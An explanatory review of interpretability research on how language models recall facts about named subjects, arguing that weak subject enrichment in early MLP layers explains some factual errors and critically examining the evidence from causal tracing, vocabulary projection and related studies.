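# Weak subject enrichment as a source of factual errors in language models

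## How a language model recalls a fact about a named subject

A language model continues a text by predicting what comes next, piece by piece. To answer a question about a named person, place or thing, it has to supply the facts from its parameters, the numbers it learned in training. In the models whose internals researchers have examined, early and middle layers add facts about the subject to the representation of its name as the model processes the name. This step is called subject enrichment. Later layers then select the fact that answers the question. If enrichment adds too little, the later layers have no correct fact to select, and the model may still produce a wrong answer.

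Llama-2-7b-chat, a seven-billion-parameter model that Meta released in 2023, continued the sentence "Asprey's headquarters are in" with "New", although Asprey is a London jeweller. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanisms of Non-Factual Hallucination in Language Models*, classified this as an error that begins with missing knowledge about the subject. Two older and smaller models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, correctly complete "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple". Each sentence names a subject and a relation (where its headquarters are, who owns it) and leaves out the answer. Nothing in the wording connects Beats Music with Apple, so the connection has to come from inside the model.

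### Tokens, layers and a running sum

Before a language model processes text, a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, pieces from a fixed vocabulary that are often only parts of words. GPT-2's tokenizer has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens and splits the name of the Italian sprinter Pietro Mennea into four: Piet, ro, Men, nea. Each token gets a position in the sequence and a starting vector, a long list of numbers that the model looks up in a table. The starting vector for "nea" is the same in every name that ends with it, so it can hold almost no information about Mennea. The model has to combine the four tokens into one representation, a step researchers call detokenization, before it can recall anything about him.

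The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 48 in GPT-2 XL and 28 in GPT-J. A layer does not replace the vector at a position. It adds two things to it:

x(l) = x(l−1) + a(l) + m(l)

Here x(l) is the vector at some position after layer l, a(l) is the output of that layer's attention heads, and m(l) is the output of its MLP (multi-layer perceptron).

Attention heads are the only parts that move information between positions. A head assigns weights to the current position and the ones before it, and copies in a mixture of their contents according to those weights. It has no access to later positions. The MLP works on one position at a time:

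m(l) = W₂ · σ(W₁ · (x(l−1) + a(l)))

W₁ and W₂ are matrices of parameters, and σ is a simple nonlinear function. (GPT-J runs attention and MLP in parallel, so its MLP does not receive the a(l) of the same layer.) Many researchers treat the MLP as a store of associations. Each row of W₁ is a pattern, and the better the incoming vector matches it, the more of the corresponding column of W₂ is added to the sum. A row that responds to a composer's name can therefore add a column related to music.

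Because attention heads can use only the current and earlier tokens, the last token of a name is the first position where the whole name is available. This is called the last-subject position, and the vector there is called the subject representation. Since this vector is a sum of contributions, a researcher can easily test one of them by setting it to zero, running the rest of the model as usual, and checking how the output changes.

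After the last layer, the model predicts the next token by multiplying the vector at the final position by an output matrix with one row for every token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a score (its logit), and the model converts the scores into probabilities. Vocabulary projection, also known as the logit lens, applies the same multiplication to a vector from an earlier layer. This ranks the tokens, and a human reader can often interpret the highest-ranked ones.

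Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, projected GPT-2 XL's representation of the hockey player Mark Messier onto the vocabulary. At layer 25 the leading tokens included Jr, Sr, Junior and Clarence, which may reflect only that the subject looks like a name. By layer 35 they included hockey, NHL and three clubs Messier played for, the Rangers, Canucks and Oilers, but also the Islanders and the Leafs, for whom he never played. A projection therefore shows roughly what a vector is associated with, not which facts are true of the subject. Projections are least reliable in the early layers, where the vectors may not yet be in a form that the output matrix can decode, so the absence of relevant tokens there is weak evidence that the information is missing.

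### Three steps from name to answer

Geva and colleagues describe recall as three steps, and "Beats Music is owned by" is one of their examples.

Enrichment happens first, at the last-subject position, which here is the token "Music". Its vector starts out the same as for any other use of the word. Attention brings in the rest of the name, and then the MLPs add associations. In GPT-2 XL, Geva and colleagues found a column of the layer-20 MLP matrix that contributed strongly at this position, and whose projection includes Technologies, Apple, iPod, iOS and cloud. The words "is owned by" come after the name, and no position has access to later ones, so the vector at "Music" would be identical if the sentence went on to ask when the service was launched. The model therefore has to add attributes of the subject in general, which may not include the one asked for.

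Meanwhile, information about the relation moves to the final position, the token "by". In a gradient analysis, which estimates how much each position contributes to the output at each layer, "owned" mattered only in the first few layers, after which the final position seems to have absorbed the relation. The subject mattered for much longer, until about two thirds of the way through the layers when averaged over the whole dataset.

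In the next step, extraction, attention heads in the upper layers attend from the final position to the subject representation and copy the attribute that fits the relation. "Apple" then becomes the top-ranked prediction.

### Causal tracing, the earlier step

The reason for looking at the last-subject position comes from a paper published a year earlier, *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022). Its method, causal tracing, runs the model three times on a sentence such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". In the clean run, the model predicts "Seattle", and the researchers save every internal vector. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the starting vectors of "The Space Needle", and the probability of "Seattle" falls sharply. The third run uses the same noise but restores one saved vector, at one position and one layer. If the probability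 of "Seattle" recovers, that vector carried information the answer depends on.

Over 1,000 factual statements in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single vector at the subject's last token, at layer 15, recovered 8.7 points. When Meng and colleagues restored MLP and attention outputs separately at that token, the MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points and the attention outputs only 1.6.

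In a variant of the experiment that bears more directly on enrichment, Meng and colleagues restored a clean vector at a low layer but froze the MLPs above it at their corrupted values. The clean vector then no longer restored the correct answer, whereas the effect of restoring vectors at higher layers hardly depended on the MLPs. Freezing attention made no such difference. The low-layer vector seems to identify the subject, which the MLPs then use to produce facts. This fits the researchers' proposal that middle MLP layers take in a representation of the subject and output memorized properties of it.

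*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) repeated the tracing in GPT-J and found a similar structure, except that attention in the earliest layers also had a strong effect at the subject's last token. The paper attributes this effect to the model recognizing a name of several tokens.

Causal tracing is known to be an imperfect guide to where a model stores facts. Researchers usually restore several adjacent layers at once, so they can locate a fact only approximately. More seriously, *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) showed that a fact can be rewritten by changing weights in layers other than the ones tracing points to. Tracing finds vectors that carry information about the subject, but it doesn't show which parameters put that information there or what the information is.

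### Measuring enrichment

Geva and colleagues took queries from CounterFact, a dataset built by Meng and colleagues. For each model, they kept a sample of queries it answered correctly, 1,209 for GPT-2 XL and 1,199 for GPT-J.

To establish the order of events, they blocked attention from the final position to other positions, over a window of nine layers in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J. Blocking attention to the subject in the middle-to-upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the remaining words had the most effect in earlier layers, where the probability fell by 35% to 45%. These figures are somewhat inflated, because GPT-style models rely on the first position in the text whatever token is there, and in many queries that token belongs to the subject. When the first position was left open, the 60% drop shrank to 40%, but the two effects still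 peaked in the same order. In GPT-2 XL, the prediction usually stayed the same if the final position could attend to the last token of the subject's name but to no other part of it.

Next they needed a number for how much a subject representation contains. Their attributes rate works as follows. For each subject they retrieved 100 paragraphs from the English Wikipedia, kept those in which the name appears exactly, cut the text into tokens, and threw out common words and very short fragments. That left a little over 1,000 candidate attributes per subject. They then projected the subject representation onto the vocabulary and took the 50 highest tokens. *From Raw Corpora to Domain Benchmarks* (2025), which reuses the measure, gives the general formula:

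attributes rate = |top-k tokens ∩ candidate attributes| / k × 100%

with k = 50 in the original study.

At the last-subject position, the rate rose through the layers to nearly 50%, well above the rate at other positions in the middle and upper layers. The starting vectors cannot account for this, because their rate was only 4.1% in GPT-2 XL and 11.5% in GPT-J when averaged over the tokens of a name. Even the best token in each name averaged 19.3% and 28.6%, respectively.

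To find out which components enrich the subject representation, Geva and colleagues set the MLP outputs at the last-subject position to zero, ten consecutive layers at a time, and measured the rate at layer 40 of GPT-2 XL. Removing the early MLP outputs cut the rate by about 88%. If it started near its peak, that leaves roughly three relevant tokens out of fifty. Removing attention outputs cut the rate by less than 30%. GPT-J behaved similarly. This is the main evidence that the early MLPs enrich the representation. The measure is crude, but the difference between the two figures is large enough that this hardly matters.

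The attributes rate is a crude measure, though. It counts any token that appears near the subject's name in Wikipedia, whether or not it is true of the subject, so a rival team's name could raise the score of the vector for Messier. The rate also doesn't depend on the question being asked. Geva and colleagues found that when attention extracted the correct answer, its average rank in the subject's own projection was 999.5, which is high for a vocabulary of 50,000 but well outside the top 50. A high attributes rate shows that a vector is rich in material about the subject, but not that it contains a particular fact.

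Geva and colleagues also tested whether extraction depends on enrichment. They counted an extraction whenever the attention output at the final position, projected onto the vocabulary, had the model's eventual answer as its top token. This happened in at least one layer for 68.2% of queries in GPT-2 XL and 76.7% in GPT-J. MLP outputs at the final position met the same criterion for 31.3% and 41% of queries, so attention is the main route but not the only one. They then gave the attention heads in later layers subject vectors from the embedding table or an early layer, before enrichment was complete. This reduced extraction by up to 50%. Doing the same with vectors at other positions had a weaker effect.

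I would read the half that survived as carefully as the half that disappeared.

A poorly enriched subject does not always lead to a wrong answer, because an attention head can store the link between a token of the name and the answer in its parameters. At least one head did so in 30.2% of the extractions in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J. For instance, one head in layer 37 of GPT-2 XL maps the token "iPod" to "Apple", which is enough for the model to name the maker of the iPod Classic with little help from the MLPs.

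### Newer models

The figures above describe only GPT-2 XL (2019, 1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (2021, 6 billion parameters), which are both small and old. Later studies have repeated parts of the work on newer models, though still on ones small enough for researchers to study their internals.

Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, ran tracing and knockout experiments on 17 models. In the GPT family and most of the LLaMA models, early MLPs at the last-subject position mattered most, as in earlier studies. The Qwen models, and most of the DeepSeek models derived from them, also depended on attention in the earliest layers. Choe and colleagues conclude that Qwen stores much of its factual knowledge in attention, but their results leave room for doubt. Severing the most influential MLP layer in Qwen-2.5-1.5B reduced the tracing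 effect by 83.6%, while severing the most influential attention layer reduced it by 8.3%. They attribute the smaller reduction to information bypassing the blocked attention layer. But early attention also combines the tokens of a name, and a model that cannot combine them will fail to recall the fact wherever it is stored.

*The Intrusion Pathway* (Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) measured enrichment in five models, from GPT-2 XL to Llama-3.1-8B, as part of a study of irrelevant context. In all five, the MLP outputs at the last-subject position favoured the subject's own attributes over those of another subject, which is a stricter test than the attributes rate. Cancelling the early MLP outputs there lowered the logit of the correct answer by 3.10 to 5.46. If the other logits are held fixed, this cuts the answer's odds against any competitor by a factor of about 22 to 235.

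The preference for the subject's own attributes was mostly strongest in late layers (layer 30 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B), even though the damage came from removing early ones. Vocabulary projection may not detect what the early layers write. Kukreja and colleagues also point out that cancelling an MLP's output removes everything in it, not just attributes, so lost enrichment cannot account for all the damage. The same caution applies to the older knockouts.

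Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) give the most detailed account of enrichment itself in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*. For each of two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, they took 2,000 prompts that the model answered correctly and froze the subject's vectors at a given layer, so that every higher layer received the same vectors. The earliest layer at which they could do this and still get the correct answer was on average 4.6 of 32 in Llama and 8.0 of 36 in Qwen. So enrichment for a single fact finishes early, even if many later layers go on adding other attributes to the vector.

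Hochman and colleagues next looked for the smallest set of layers that was still enough for the model to recall the fact. The set usually contained several layers, and 33% of the sets in Llama and 79% in Qwen skipped at least one layer. In about four cases out of five, they also found a different set that worked, with more layers and deeper in the model, so the fact is not held in any single layer. It is unclear whether a model ever uses the deeper set without intervention.

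Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up The Facts*, found that recall consists of several independent mechanisms whose contributions add up in favor of the correct answer. If so, a thin subject representation removes only some of those contributions, and the model can still base an answer on the rest.

### From correct answers to wrong ones

Geva and colleagues studied only questions that the models answered correctly, so their results don't directly show why models make errors. If correct answers depend on enrichment, failed enrichment could cause wrong ones, but it may not be the usual cause. A model could also answer wrongly because the relation never reached the final position, or because attention heads copied the wrong attribute from a good representation of the subject.

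Weak enrichment means that the early and middle layers add few or no correct attributes of the subject, which leaves a "thin" representation. An enrichment error is a wrong answer that researchers have traced to weak enrichment, as in the Asprey example. An extraction error is a wrong answer given even though the subject representation contained the correct attribute. In an example from Yu and colleagues, a model asked for a twin city of Toulouse has plenty of information about the city but wrongly answers "Paris", which is strongly associated with Toulouse.

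These definitions are hard to apply because they depend on what counts as "present". In the successful extractions that Geva and colleagues examined, the answer ranked around thousandth in the subject's projection, so an error is not necessarily an enrichment error just because the answer is missing from the top 50. A vector may also hold the answer in a form that the output matrix does not decode. Telling the two kinds of error apart requires comparing the subject representations behind right and wrong answers, as Yu and colleagues did a year later.

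## What the subject's representation contains when the answer is wrong

Yu and colleagues checked whether the information a model had added to the subject's name included the correct answer, to find the step at which recall had failed. They posted a first version of the paper in March 2024. For the published version, *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2024), they used more questions, replaced GPT-2 XL with a newer model and sorted the errors by a different rule, and some of the results changed.

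### The questions

The questions come from ParaRel, a dataset that words each fact in several ways and leaves the answer off the end of each sentence. Yu and colleagues kept only facts with a single correct answer, such as a company's headquarters or a person's native language, which gave them about 80,000 prompts. Their appendix lists twelve relations with a total of 9,543 queries. If each query is a distinct fact, each fact appears in about eight wordings, so one unfamiliar subject can account for about eight errors.

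The researchers tested Llama-2-7b-chat, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B. For each prompt, they took the model's highest-ranked token that started with a capital letter, and marked it wrong if the correct answer did not begin with that token. They dropped prompts where none of the model's top 50 tokens was capitalized. That left 50,682 prompts for Llama-2, 41,387 for Pythia and 32,477 for GPT-J, so the set of prompts differed between models.

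Requiring a capitalized answer affects what counts as an error. In two of the paper's examples, a model completes "Mountain City Four was formed in" with "December" and ends a sentence about the Ukrainian magazine Korrespondent with "April". A month is a sensible way to finish "was formed in" and is wrong only because the dataset expects a place, though Yu and colleagues describe such answers as often nonsensical. "New", the wrong answer for the jeweller Asprey, may be the start of "New York". These answers look like guesses from the wording around the name, which is all a model can use if the name contributes nothing.

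Some of the dataset's labels are also wrong. The paper's main example of an extraction error is "Vladimir Nabokov was born in", which the dataset labels "Germany" and Llama-2 completed with "Russia". Nabokov was born in Saint Petersburg, so the model was right. Wrong labels like this probably inflate the extraction group more than the enrichment group, because a model with plenty of information about Nabokov will also associate him with Germany, where he lived for fifteen years. It is also unclear which model made some of the errors, because the March version lists the Korrespondent and Asprey examples under GPT-2 XL, while the published version lists the same wrong answers under Llama-2.

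### The 1% rule

At every layer, Yu and colleagues projected the MLP output at the last-subject position onto the vocabulary. The score of the answer token o at layer l is

score(l, o) = e(o) · LayerNorm(m(l))

where m(l) is the MLP output, LayerNorm is a rescaling step that the model applies before its output matrix, and e(o) is that matrix's row for o. They ranked all tokens by score and kept the answer's best rank across the layers. If the best rank falls outside the top 1% of the vocabulary, they class the error as an enrichment error. The cutoff is rank 320 for Llama-2, which has a smaller vocabulary, and rank 502 for the other two. If the answer enters the top 1% in even one layer, they assume that enrichment worked and class the error as an extraction error. For the vast majority of questions that the models answered correctly, the answer did enter the top 1%.

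The last two columns below convert the published shares into shares of all prompts.

| Model | Correct | Enrichment errors, % of errors | Enrichment errors, % of all prompts | Extraction errors, % of all prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 49.7% | 22.1% | 11.1% | 39.2% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 24.8% | 30.2% | 22.7% | 52.5% |
| GPT-J | 26.6% | 67.3% | 49.4% | 24.0% |

By this rule, enrichment fails on one prompt in nine in Llama-2 and on nearly half in GPT-J. Yu and colleagues suggest that GPT-J may have less general world knowledge than the more recent models. That is hard to reconcile with the first column, where GPT-J does slightly better than Pythia, a model of similar size that EleutherAI trained on the same text collection. The prompts kept for the two models differ, which may explain part of the gap. It is at least as likely that GPT-J's output matrix is worse at decoding its MLP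 outputs, in which case the 67.3% partly reflects the decoding method.

### How far to trust the rule

Suppose that a representation contained nothing about the answer, so that the answer's rank in each layer was random and independent of the others. The probability of it entering the top 1% in at least one of 32 layers would be

1 − 0.99³² ≈ 0.275

and for GPT-J's 28 layers it would be 0.245. About a quarter of completely empty representations would then pass as enriched. If every error with real enrichment also passed, the true share of enrichment errors would be the observed share divided by 0.725 (0.755 for GPT-J). This would raise it from 22.1% to about 30% in Llama-2, from 30.2% to 42% in Pythia and from 67.3% to 89% in GPT-J.

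These corrected figures are only an illustration, because neither assumption holds. Outputs of neighboring layers are probably correlated, which makes a lucky hit less likely. But most of the answers are countries, cities, languages and companies. A vector that encodes only that a name looks like a place may push every country name up the ranking, and the correct country would enter the top 1% along with the rest. The researchers could have measured the real rate of lucky hits by looking up the answers for other subjects with the same relation, but they report no such comparison.

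Projection is least reliable in the early layers. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) reports that the top tokens in early-layer projections come mostly from outside the thousand most frequent tokens, probably because this group contains tens of thousands of tokens and would dominate any arbitrary selection. A token's presence in an early projection is therefore no more reliable as evidence than its absence. Yu and colleagues recommend the tuned lens, a variant of the logit lens that learns a correction for each layer. Even a better lens may not be enough. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) studies function vectors, which make a model carry out a task when a researcher adds them to its internal state, but work in ways the logit lens does not detect.

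This matters because, as Hochman and colleagues found, the early layers often finish the enrichment that a given fact needs. The rule has the opposite fault in the late layers. Because it accepts a hit at any layer, it also counts hits that come too late to help, after the attention heads have finished reading from the subject.

The rule also tracks a single answer, not the range of attributes that a model has added. If a model represented Asprey as a luxury jeweller with a royal clientele but had nothing about London, the rule would group Asprey with names that the model cannot identify at all. Such partial knowledge is common. In *Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models* (2025), Google's Gemma-2 2B got at least one attribute right and at least one wrong for 1,865 of 3,669 entities.

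The subject's name sometimes contains the answer, as it does in three of the twelve sample prompts that Yu and colleagues print, one for each of their relations. Honda makes the Honda RA272, Porto is the capital of Porto District, and the Rawlings Gold Glove Award takes its name from a glove. A representation of "Honda RA272" may rank "Honda" highly just because the name includes that word.

Despite these faults, the two groups seem to differ. Averaged over the prompts, the MLP outputs at the subject carried much less information about the answer in enrichment errors than in extraction errors or correct answers. This comparison is circular on its own, because the researchers sorted the errors by the same scores. In the March version, however, Yu and colleagues sorted errors by patching, according to whether lower or upper layers contributed more to the wrong answer, and projected the MLP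 outputs only afterwards. The lower MLPs favored the correct answer about as strongly in upper-layer errors as on questions the model got right, but much less in lower-layer errors. This result is better evidence for two kinds of error than anything that depends on the 1% rule alone. Of Llama-2's 6,097 errors in that version, 31.9% were lower-layer errors.

For the published version, Yu and colleagues also measured whether attention at the end of the prompt picked out the correct answer. They took the 100 tokens that the MLPs had promoted most at the subject, and compared the attention output's score for the answer with its average score for those tokens. Attention failed to separate the answer from the alternatives in both groups. This is expected for enrichment errors, because the subject's representation contained little information about the answer. A failure in the attention heads therefore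 does not show that the error originated there.

### Outward signs

Yu and colleagues then compared the two groups on features the rule does not use. The published figures are averages over the three models. The March figures are for Llama-2 only, with errors sorted by patching.

| Feature | Published: enrichment | Published: extraction | March: lower-layer | March: upper-layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
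| Association with the correct answer | 0.47 | 1.17 | 0.40 | 0.88 |
| Association with the wrong answer | 0.81 | 1.69 | 0.85 | 2.03 |
| Robustness to noise | 0.86 | 0.45 | 0.78 | 0.51 |
| Uncertainty (entropy) | 4.54 | 4.76 | 4.39 | 4.17 |

Association strength is the inner product of the subject's and the answer's starting vectors, before any layer has processed them. In enrichment errors, the subject is weakly associated with both the right and the wrong answer, which fits completions such as "April". But starting vectors hold almost no information about a particular subject, so the measure may mainly reflect how closely the pieces of a name resemble the answer. In both enrichment and extraction errors, the subject is more strongly associated with the wrong answer than with the right one, so a misleading association is not specific to extraction errors.

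To measure robustness, the researchers added random noise to the subject's starting vectors and counted how often the model still preferred its wrong answer to the correct one. It did so 86% of the time in enrichment errors and 45% in extraction errors. Yu and colleagues think that in an extraction error the model has already retrieved the correct answer and is one step away from selecting it. At least part of the difference has a simpler explanation. If "Toulouse" strongly suggests "Paris", adding noise to the name weakens that association, and the model may then prefer the correct answer even if it never retrieved it. When a wrong answer comes from the wording of the prompt, adding noise to the name should change little. Under either explanation, enrichment errors depend less on the subject than extraction errors do.

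Uncertainty is measured as the entropy of the model's next-token distribution, −Σ p log p, which is higher when the probability is spread over more tokens. In the published paper, Yu and colleagues write that the models are less certain when they make enrichment errors, but the entropy they report for these errors is the lower of the two, 4.54 against 4.76. The March figures for Llama-2, 4.39 against 4.17, do support the claim, which is worded nearly the same in both versions. The numbers were probably changed without revising the sentence. The conference proceedings still contain the mismatch.

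The gap is about 0.22 in each version, and the researchers give no measure of spread. If they pooled all the errors across models, GPT-J would supply about half of the enrichment errors but only 16% of the extraction errors, so a difference between GPT-J and the other models could look like a difference between kinds of error. The published figures aren't enough to tell whether enrichment errors come with more uncertainty or less.

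### Sorting errors by how much the model used the subject

A later study by Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, suggests more uncertainty. They sorted errors by how much the output depended on the subject, which they measured by blocking attention from the subject's tokens and seeing how far the next-token distribution shifted. They called an error associated if the shift was larger than the average for correct answers, and unassociated otherwise. Their example of an associated error is "Chicago" as Barack Obama's birthplace, since Obama has strong ties to the city. "Portland" as the birthplace of the little-known Brenda Johnston is unassociated.

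An error is unassociated if the model predicts nearly the same thing with or without access to the subject. These made up 84% of Llama-3-8B's errors (7,381 of 8,787) and 86% of Mistral-7B's. In these errors the models spread their probability over many possible answers, and the entropy was much higher than for associated errors or correct answers. Yu and colleagues wrote the same, but their published figures show the opposite. The sorting method partly guarantees the high entropy, because it selects predictions that are close to those made without the subject, which are usually vague.

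The 84% and the 22.1% that Yu and colleagues found in Llama-2 measure different things. If the subject representation contains the answer but the attention heads hardly read from it, the error counts as an extraction error under the 1% rule and as an unassociated one for Cheang and colleagues. Their threshold is also strict, because it is the average shift for correct answers, and some correct answers must fall below that average. The questions were probably harder too, since Llama-3-8B answered only 28.5% correctly. Neither percentage estimates how often weak enrichment causes errors in ordinary use.

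Cheang and colleagues also measured the length (norm) of the subject representation, which does not depend on the output matrix. In the middle layers, it was about 5% shorter for unassociated errors than for correct answers. For associated errors, there was almost no difference. This fits the idea that the layers add less to the representations of subjects the model stores little information about, but the effect is small, and length does not measure whether the additions are correct.

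### Real names and invented ones

All these studies start from a question with a known answer. Contrastive projection, which Tuomi (2026), in *Contrastive Projection*, developed into a general way of reading internal states, does not need one. It runs the model on two closely matched prompts, subtracts one internal vector from the other at the same layer, and projects the difference:

Δlogits = (h₁ − h₂) · Wᵀ

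where h₁ and h₂ are the two vectors and W is the output matrix. An ordinary projection from a middle layer is often full of words such as "not" and "more", which could follow almost any text. Both prompts share these, so the subtraction cancels them. The highest-scoring tokens then show what is specific to the first prompt, and the lowest-scoring ones what is specific to the second.

Tuomi used this to compare real and invented people in Phi-2, a Microsoft model with 2.7 billion parameters. The model continued the prompt "Nikola Tesla, born in 1856, invented the" with "Tesla coil". Given a prompt of the same form about the invented Ludvig von Vogelkirche, it credited him with the "first practical electric motor". At layer 28, the tokens for Tesla included "alternating" and "electric", while those for Vogelkirche were "Vog", "v", "von" and "Von". The tokens for Marie Curie included "radio",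 "Radiation" and "radioactive". Those for her invented counterpart, Helena Brandström, were "Brand" and a few single letters, although Phi-2 had credited her with discovering a new species of moth.

The names in these pairs differ in length (Vogelkirche's is seven tokens longer than Tesla's), so some of the difference in results could come from the position of the final word. Tuomi repeated the test with an invented person, Halvard Kessler, whose name had the same number of tokens as the real one in each pair. Length does not explain the result, because Tesla, Curie and Newton still produced relevant tokens ("gravity" and "Laws" for Newton), while Kessler produced pieces of the name and junk such as "helicop" and "lake".

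Phi-2 was less certain about the invented inventors, with entropies of 3.4 to 6.3 against 1.5 to 2.5 for the real ones. But higher entropy is not a reliable sign that a subject is invented. Asked for the height of Mount Cook, the highest peak in New Zealand, the model gave the correct 3,724 metres with an entropy of 2.14. For a fictional Mount Silverhorn in the same range, it gave about 2,800 metres with an entropy of 2.36. The difference between the two vectors distinguished the mountains more clearly. Mount Cook's side had "climbers", "Peaks" and "volcano", though Mount Cook is not a volcano, while Silverhorn's had only round numbers such as 1100 and 1200.

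The main limitation for studying enrichment is that Tuomi took the readings from the last token of the prompt rather than the last token of the name. An empty reading there could mean that the early layers added nothing to "Kessler" or that the attention heads passed nothing on. The first is far more plausible because Kessler is invented, but that assumption would not be safe for an obscure real person. Tuomi also chose the pairs by hand and presents the most illustrative of several hundred readings.

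Nor does an empty reading prove an empty vector. Tuomi estimates that a token stands out only if its direction accounts for more than a fraction

f* = 2 ln(2V) / (d + 2 ln(2V))

of the vector's squared length, where V is the size of the vocabulary and d is the number of dimensions. For Phi-2 this is 0.89%. Anything weaker is lost among chance alignments, and some information may not line up with any token at all. In a separate test on Qwen2.5-1.5B, Tuomi compared "hot dog" with "cold dog" at the word "dog", and no food word came higher than 60th. A probe reading the same position still identified the hot dog as food with near certainty.

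The words also vary from model to model. Tuomi examined four contrasts, such as hot against cold, in five copies of a small Pythia model that differed only in their random starting parameters. All five made the same distinctions, but their top ten tokens hardly overlapped. If larger models behave the same way, this is another reason to be cautious about a rule that depends on the rank of one particular token.

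### What invented names can show about obscure ones

An invented name is a useful baseline because the model has learned no facts about its bearer, so everything in the representation must come from the pieces of the name and the rest of the sentence. For Vogelkirche, this was enough to produce a fluent and specific wrong answer. If the representation of an obscure real name looked equally empty, weak enrichment would be a reasonable explanation for errors about it. However, Tuomi did not test any obscure real names, and comparing Tesla with Vogelkirche covers only the two extremes.

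Judging by their answers, models seem to treat nonexistent and rare names alike. In *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) built more than 60,000 nonexistent terms and entities, such as "Battle for Wagner", by recombining parts of real ones, and kept only those that never occur in a collection of over two trillion tokens. They compared how often eight models declined to answer questions about these, about rare real concepts (at most 15 occurrences) and about common ones (at least 500). Across 64 combinations of model, dataset and question type, the rate for nonexistent concepts had a correlation of 0.755 with the rate for rare concepts and 0.322 with the rate for common ones.

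The correlation shows that models tend to decline to answer about rare entities more often in settings where they also decline more often about invented ones. It does not show that the two rates are equal or that the internal representations are similar. Jung and Gonen also removed the names of people from their source data, so the result does not directly cover cases like Kessler. The two people who rated a sample of the material found the invented entities less specific than real rare ones, which may make the invented ones easier for a model to treat as unfamiliar.

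A rare name can also differ from an invented one in a way that no such comparison will detect. A name that occurs fifteen times in the training text may have left a trace in the parameters, perhaps the person's occupation or country, or a fact the model can produce only when the question is worded in a certain way. The parameters hold no facts about an invented person, so invented names cannot help distinguish a fact the model never learned from one it learned but fails to retrieve.

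## Experiments that alter the early layers

To test whether a thin representation caused a wrong answer, researchers alter an internal vector, let the model finish its computation and check whether the answer changes. The usual technique is patching, in which the researcher saves a vector from one run of the model and uses it to replace the corresponding vector in another run. Finding a thin representation is not enough to establish the cause, because the later layers might have failed with a fuller one too.

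### Noise as a cure

Yu and colleagues took causal tracing, which Meng and colleagues had designed for correct answers, and applied it to wrong ones. They compared the model's wrong answer with the correct one through the log ratio

y = log [p(wrong) / p(correct)]

which is positive as long as the model prefers the wrong answer. Each question then went through the model three times.

In the original run, the model receives the prompt "Asprey's headquarters are in" and predicts "New" instead of "London". The researchers calculate y and save every internal vector.

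The noisy run adds random noise to the starting vector of the subject's first token. It keeps a noise sample only if the sample lowers y, and it collects ten such samples per question.

In the restored run, they use the same noise but put back one vector from the original run, such as the output of a single MLP. They calculate y again, and the effect of that vector is

effect = y(restored) − y(noisy)

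A large effect means that this one vector brings back much of the wrong answer's lead.

In all three models in the March version, the largest effects came from MLP outputs at the subject in the lower layers and from attention and MLP outputs at the last token in the upper layers. Yu and colleagues sorted the errors by averaging the effects at the last token over the upper half of the layers and subtracting the average effect at the subject's first token over the lower half. They called an error early-site if the result was negative and late-site otherwise. In Llama-2, 1,945 errors (31.9%) were early-site and 4,152 (68.1%) were late-site.

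The two shares of early errors, 31.9% and 22.1%, are not comparable, because the March and published versions use different methods and question sets. The March method depends on which components sustain the wrong answer's lead, so it can count an error as early-site even when the MLPs promoted the correct answer, if they promoted the wrong one more. The published version replaced this method with the 1% rule, which depends only on how high the correct answer ranks in the MLP outputs at the subject. The March version also accepted several correct answers where a subject has them, such as the twin cities of Toulouse, and covered only about a quarter as many errors in Llama-2 as the published version.

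### What the noise does

In the original form of causal tracing, the noise destroys correct information. Yu and colleagues reversed this by starting with a run that gives a wrong answer and using noise to correct it. But noise contains no facts, so if a model never learned that Asprey has its headquarters in London, scrambling the name cannot supply that information.

The noise can still lower y, because y falls whenever the wrong answer loses probability relative to the correct one. With the name scrambled, the model can use only the rest of the sentence, and London is a reasonable guess for the headquarters of almost any company. Yu and colleagues discarded the roughly 29% of noise samples that did not lower y. They report that the remaining samples lowered it from 11.7 to 2.3 on average. The wrong answer was therefore typically still about 10 times (e^2.3) as probable as the correct one,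 down from about 120,000 times (e^11.7).

In the published version, Yu and colleagues describe a stricter filter, y < 1, and write that it keeps only noise that makes the model prefer the correct answer. That would require y < 0. When y is just below 1, the wrong answer is still about 2.7 times as probable as the correct one. The appendix describes the old filter and gives the old averages.

A large effect at an early MLP has at least two possible explanations. The MLP's original output may have promoted the wrong answer, which is a different fault from failing to add the correct one. "Japan" as the origin of mantecadas, a Spanish pastry, could be such an error if the early layers associate some piece of the unfamiliar word with Japan. Or the original output may have been nearly empty, and the noise happened to make the MLP produce something that favored the correct answer. This is more likely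 than it sounds, because the researchers selected the noise for lowering y. Neither explanation implies that the MLP had the right fact available and failed to add it. Reporting the probabilities of the two answers separately would have helped to tell the explanations apart, but the published effects are all changes in the ratio.

Another problem with the March split is that it measures early effects at the subject's first token, before the model has processed the rest of the name. For names of several tokens, the "early-site" label therefore reflects how much the wrong answer depends on the first token, and this dependence may have little to do with the information the model has stored about the subject.

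The published version corrects this by measuring MLP effects at the subject's last token. It also uses patching to check errors that Yu and colleagues had already sorted by the 1% rule. In enrichment errors, most of the vectors with large effects were outputs of lower MLPs, and in extraction errors they were outputs of upper attention heads. This is the best result the method has produced, because the 1% rule does not use the noise and could have grouped the errors differently. The result supports the claim that the two groups of errors depend on different parts of the model, but it does not show whether the early MLPs add too little information or the wrong information.

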